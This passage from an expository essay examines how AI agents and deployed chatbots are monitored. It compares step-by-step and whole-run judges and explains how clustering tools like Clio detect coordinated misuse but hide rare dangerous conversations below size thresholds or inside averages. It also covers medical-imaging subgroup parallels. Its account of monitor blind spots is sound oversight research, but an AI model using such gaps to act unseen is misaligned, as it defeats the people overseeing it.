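
Gu and colleagues note that people can disagree about when the evidence becomes sufficient, but the irreversible action sets the last useful moment. They therefore measured timing from that action.

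### A whole run is not the same as a summary

Giving one verdict on a whole run doesn't have to hide any detail from the judge. In Mohammadi's customer-support test, the successful judge gave only one verdict per run, but it could read every step.

Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor gives a verdict at every step and keeps track of earlier steps, but it reads only a summary. Suppose an agent has read a customer file and is about to email either an anonymous summary or the raw records. The monitor's summary shows the same data sensitivity, kind of tool and reversibility in both cases. In terms of the argument's second premise, swapping the harmless email for the harmful one doesn't change the monitor's input, so it has to treat them alike. The monitor that Wang, Poskitt and colleagues built has the same limitation, because experts choose which facts it tracks. If it tracks only the stove, the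 agent's location and the time, it can't detect a towel lying next to the flame.

Even with a complete record, the judge may not use all of it. Feng and colleagues found that five models identified 43% of obligations when at most four actions came after the first obligation arose, but only 25% when more than sixteen did. The share also fell from 58% with one obligation to 24% with five. Longer runs may have been harder in other ways, but given these results, an operator might reasonably ask for verdicts during a run as well as at the end.

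### Changing only the unit of judgement

None of these studies gave the same model the same complete records and asked for a verdict on each step in one condition and a single verdict on the whole run in the other. That comparison would isolate the effect of judging steps rather than runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori's two language-model judges differed in how much history they read, but both judged single steps. The guards that Gu and colleagues compared were trained differently. Zheng and colleagues reported that StepGuard was 83.0% accurate on finished runs and 84.8% accurate on single steps, but on different test sets.

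Two training experiments come closer. In one, Gu and colleagues trained the same starting model in several ways, changing only how rewards affected its decisions. The resulting guards all judged runs step by step.

| How training assigned credit | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole run | 31.5% | 26.6% |
| A score per step, compared across the whole task | 34.8% | 25.7% |
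| A score per step, compared only at the same point in the run | 26.4% | 29.9% |

Splitting the reward into smaller units did not automatically help. Comparing scores across the whole task made the guard miss more harmful runs than a single score did. Comparing scores only at the same point made it miss fewer harmful runs but interrupt more safe ones.

In the other experiment, Zheng and colleagues added labels for unfinished runs to the training data while keeping the number of examples the same. Accuracy on finished runs rose from 80.4% to 83.8%, so training on unfinished runs seems to help a model judge finished ones.

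In a direct test, both judges would need to work from the finished record. A live judge can't read steps that haven't happened yet, so the one judging steps would otherwise have less information. The researchers would also have to adjust the judges so that both wrongly flagged the same share of safe runs, because judging every step gives more chances for a false alarm. They could then compare how many harmful runs each judge missed.

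## Monitoring deployed systems through clusters

Even a judge that reads a complete run can't detect some kinds of misuse, because each run is harmless on its own and only the number of similar runs reveals the misuse. An overseer can detect it only by judging many runs together. Companies that run chatbots and agents do this partly by clustering conversations. Clustering can uncover harm that no single conversation shows, but it can also hide the rarest and most harmful conversations.

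### How Clio turns conversations into clusters

Clio is Anthropic's tool for studying how people use its Claude models without staff having to read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A small language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user asked for. It writes at most two sentences and leaves out names and other private details.
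2. A second program turns each summary into an embedding, and the k-means algorithm clusters the embeddings.
3. Clio drops any cluster that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
4. A larger model names and describes each remaining cluster. It reads 50 summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, so that the description sets the cluster apart from its neighbours.
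5. Another model removes any description that still contains private information.

Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy from broad topics to narrow ones. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated check found private information in about 10% of the conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions.

Clustering gives accurate results for broad topics and common uses. Tamkin and colleagues generated about 19,500 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio put 94% of them in the right category. The figure fell to 84% for a second set about harmful topics, partly because Claude was evasive about them. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) also found that clusters gave similar results to individual conversations for questions such as how much each occupation uses AI.

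### Misuse that only the group reveals

Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of these conversations broke Anthropic's rules. When staff investigated the accounts, they found a coordinated spam operation and removed it. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Clio also helped expose accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

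In the spam case, the evidence was the size of the cluster, so even a perfect judge of single conversations would have missed the spam. Grouping by meaning also helped, because some spam operations varied their wording enough to get past simpler programs that look for matching text.

For such investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum cluster size or the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. The minimum size therefore hides rare behaviour from researchers and the public but not from the safety team.

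### How a rare conversation disappears

Suppose one conversation in a research run contains an unusual and very dangerous request. If k-means gives the conversation its own cluster, Clio drops the cluster for being too small. If k-means puts the conversation in a large cluster, the cluster's description will probably not mention the request. In a cluster of 10,000 conversations, the model that writes the description has a 0.5% chance of reading that conversation's summary. Even if the model reads the summary, its instructions are to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries rather than one or two.

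The tool is now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the company now merges some clusters that are too small to release. A merged cluster can combine unrelated activities under one description.

Better clustering can't reveal a behaviour that appears in too few conversations to meet the minimum cluster size. If the minimum is 50 conversations and the sample contains a million, a behaviour that occurs in fewer than one conversation in 20,000 will usually be missed. In a sample of 250,000, roughly the size that three outside research groups received in 2026, that threshold rises to one in 5,000. Requiring a minimum number of accounts can also hide frequent behaviour, because a thousand conversations may all come from one account.

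Clio's safety runs do not apply the minimum cluster size, but a large cluster can still hide a rare conversation. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. They also keep the number of clusters secret, because an attacker could use it to estimate how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

Other biases in Clio make some harmful conversations more visible. When a long conversation covered several topics, the summarising model sometimes left out requests, but it usually kept the more harmful ones. The instructions for naming clusters also favour clear descriptions of harm, so a cluster can sound worse than its typical member. These biases make cluster names unreliable evidence of how common a harm is. Anthropic advises researchers to measure that with a classifier that sorts every conversation into fixed categories.

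### Checks on individual conversations

Anthropic has other safeguards for single cases. It trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, and separate Trust and Safety classifiers can flag or block conversations. Authorised staff can read the flagged ones. Anthropic's announcement of the tool, *Clio* (2024), presents it as a supplement to these safeguards.

Clio can also show where the classifiers go wrong. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 by how concerning they were. They compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly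 flagged job applications and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics.

This comparison can find whole categories that the classifiers handle badly. If the classifiers miss one severe case in a cluster of 1,000 conversations, the share flagged changes by only 0.1 percentage points, which nobody would notice. The argument's fourth premise, that no finer check catches the dangerous action, is false for any conversation the classifiers catch. But the cluster comparison can't show how often they miss an isolated severe case.

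### Nearly a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines what agents do with their tools. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. Claude scored each call for risk, from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). The researchers then clustered similar calls and averaged the scores in each cluster. They excluded clusters with too few calls or customers.

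Most clusters had low average risk. The highest average the study lists is 6.0, for calls that hid code inside ordinary software to steal access keys. The researchers suspect that many of the riskiest clusters were security tests, but could not confirm this.

Every call had its own score, so the researchers had the information they needed to find the extremes. Averaging removed that information from the published results, just as it hid the disaster in the group of 100 actions. The scale also stops at 10, so a call that could destroy one customer's files might get the same score as one that could destroy a thousand customers' files.

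The study also reports that only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible. Many were probably harmless, since the study's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. An overseer would want to know how many of these calls were also high-risk and unsupervised.

The published percentages don't show how many irreversible calls had human involvement. About 73% of all calls appeared to have some, which leaves 27% without any. If irreversible calls were typical, about 2,200 of them had no human involved. But the percentages are also consistent with human involvement in every irreversible call, or in none of them. Claude sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the share of all calls without it may be higher than 27%.

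The researchers called their headline figures reassuring but warned that "these averages can obscure deployments at the frontier", meaning the riskiest and most independent agents. They also noted that tasks that only a few customers performed would not appear.

The study also reported how long turns in Claude Code lasted. Half lasted less than about 45 seconds, and this figure barely changed over several months. But the 99.9% quantile, the duration that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Reporting only the median would have hidden this change.

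### Better statistics and what they cost in privacy

The same approach would work for risk. The table compares four summaries of a cluster of 1,000 calls in which one call scores 10 and the rest score 1. The last column shows the most each summary of such a cluster could change if one call's score changed.

| Summary | Value | Largest effect of one call |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.009 | 0.009 |
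| 99.9% quantile | 1 | 9 |
| Number of calls scoring 8 or more | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum | 10 | 9 |

Only the maximum and the count reveal the dangerous call. The count is more informative because it distinguishes one dangerous call from 50. Counting only the calls that are both high-risk and irreversible would be even better.

However, a summary that reveals one call also reveals something about whoever made it. Suppose a cluster covers questions about a rare illness, and a newspaper has reported that a local patient used Claude for advice. A high maximum could then suggest what that patient asked. Percentages can also reveal a single conversation. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration, even if Anthropic withholds that figure.

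Differential privacy, a formal standard for protecting individuals in published data, makes the conflict exact. It requires that

$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta$$

for every possible set of results $E$. Here $M$ is the program that produces the published result, and $D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that differ by one conversation. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give more privacy. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, no result can be more than 2.7 times as likely with a given conversation as without it. Suppose a published alarm goes off 95% of the time when the data contain one dangerous conversation. It must then also go off at least 35% of the time when that conversation is missing. A reliable public alarm for a single conversation is therefore impossible under this standard.

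*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), Google's system for finding topics in conversations, uses a language model to extract keywords from each conversation. It adds random noise to the keyword counts and releases only the keywords whose noisy counts exceed a threshold. A language model then builds a list of topics from the released keywords. An earlier system, *Urania* (2025), also released only keywords that several conversations shared. Stricter privacy leaves fewer keywords and broader topics. With complete privacy, no keywords remain, and the model has to invent topics from its general knowledge.

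Clio doesn't meet this standard, because its written descriptions are hard to fit into such a formula. It relies instead on several layers of protection. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system in *CLIOPATRA* and found that these layers did not fully protect private information. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical. Outside experts who examined its published clusters could not identify any users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially, which will protect users better but also hide more rare behaviour.

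An operator can reduce the conflict between safety and privacy by giving different people different statistics. The safety team could receive the maximum for every cluster and review the calls that produced the highest values. Customers would lose some privacy because staff would read more conversations, but outsiders would learn nothing. For the public, the operator could count severe calls across the whole sample instead of within each cluster. Reporting that 40 of 998,481 calls were high-risk and irreversible would reveal little about any one customer, but readers would learn far more from it than from cluster averages.

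### Hidden subgroups in medical images

Nobody has published a measurement of how much serious harm cluster averages hide in AI monitoring. The best measured parallel is medical imaging, because doctors can relabel the images and check what a broad category was hiding.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied programs that sort X-rays into broad classes such as "collapsed lung". They used the term hidden stratification for unrecognised subgroups inside such a class. The programs' performance differed by up to 20% on clinically important subgroups.

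One program for recognising collapsed lungs scored 0.87, meaning it had an 87% chance of rating a random image with the condition above a random image without it. But 80% of the images with a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The program scored 0.94 on patients with a drain and only 0.77 on those without one. The patients without a drain had not been treated, so they were the ones in danger and most needed a correct diagnosis.

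A second program found 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90% of subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the cases and about a third of the misses. These subgroups are small, but far more common than a rare dangerous action would be. The results show that a good overall score can hide a serious weakness, but not how often it hides a one-in-10,000 failure.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the subgroups with k-means. This worked fairly well for collapsed lungs, where 84% of the images in a cluster with few errors showed drains, compared with 17% in a cluster with many errors. On a set of bone X-rays, k-means failed to separate the subgroups a radiologist had identified.

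### Training for the worst subgroup

Later researchers used the clusters to improve the programs. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, first train an ordinary classifier. They then cluster the images in each class by the features that the classifier has learned, and train a new classifier to minimise

$$\max_{c}\ \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in c} \ell_i,$$

where $n_c$ is the number of images in cluster $c$ and $\ell_i$ measures the classifier's error on image $i$. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all images, so it can neglect a small subgroup. This formula takes the average error in each cluster and concentrates on the worst.

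Across four image tasks, the method raised accuracy on the worst subgroup by up to 22 percentage points. Training with its imperfect clusters cut the error rate on that subgroup by 22% on average, less than half the 51% cut from training with the true subgroup labels. The method still averages within each cluster, so it can't protect a rare subgroup that shares a cluster with many easy images.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a newer method on 223,228 chest X-rays, using a classifier trained to detect enlarged hearts. They clustered the images into 15 subgroups using the classifier's predictions and features from a general-purpose image model. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these subgroups, but only from 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded facts such as age, sex and the angle of the X-ray.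 In one subgroup, mostly men with a high body mass index, the classifier detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts.

The method itself causes some of this wider range. Because the clustering used the classifier's predictions, it could put most of the positive predictions in one group, so almost every healthy patient in that group would be a false alarm. This happened in the least accurate subgroup. The result still helps a hospital decide which patients need a specialist's opinion, but it exaggerates how much the classifier's performance depends on the type of patient.

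Another subgroup contained many, but not all, of the patients with pacemakers. Training for that subgroup raised accuracy on pacemaker cases from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the gain could be due to chance.

### When clustering finds a rare subgroup

The smallest subgroup that Bissoto and colleagues found had 223 of the 22,281 test images, or 1%. A subgroup making up one in 10,000 images would have had about two. Sohoni and colleagues found that k-means and similar methods often missed small clusters even when they were clearly separate from the rest.

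A simple calculation explains why. The k-means algorithm tries to minimise the total squared distance between points and the centres of their clusters. Suppose $m$ rare points lie at a distance $d$ from the middle of $n$ ordinary ones, and the ordinary points follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ along their widest direction. Giving the rare points their own centre reduces the total by about $md^2$. Using that centre to split the ordinary points in two reduces it by about $0.64\,n\sigma^2$. The rare points therefore get their own cluster only if

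$$\frac{d}{\sigma} > \sqrt{0.64\,\frac{n}{m}}.$$

To get its own cluster, a rare group 1% as large as the ordinary one must be about eight standard deviations away, and a group 0.01% as large must be about 80 away. If the rare group is closer than that, the algorithm gets a better fit by splitting the ordinary points and grouping the rare ones with some of them.

More clusters make a rare group easier to separate. If 100 equal clusters divide the ordinary points, each is only 100 times as large as the rare group, and a distance of eight cluster standard deviations is enough. Sohoni and colleagues use extra clusters to find small groups, then filter out the ones that seem meaningless. In a system like Clio, however, extra clusters can push a group below the minimum size. Suppose a million conversations include 100 of a dangerous kind, and the minimum is 50. One cluster containing all 100 would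 meet the minimum, but if the algorithm split them evenly into three, the system would drop or merge all three clusters.

The features matter as much as the number of clusters. Sohoni and colleagues argue that a classifier can't perform differently on two subgroups if it represents both with the same features, because its predictions depend only on those features. A large gap in accuracy therefore implies that the subgroups' features differ in some way that clustering could use.

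This argument doesn't extend to harm, because actions with identical recorded features can have different consequences, as the two antibiotics did. Adding more clusters wouldn't separate the two unless someone also added a feature that records the fatal reaction or its cause.
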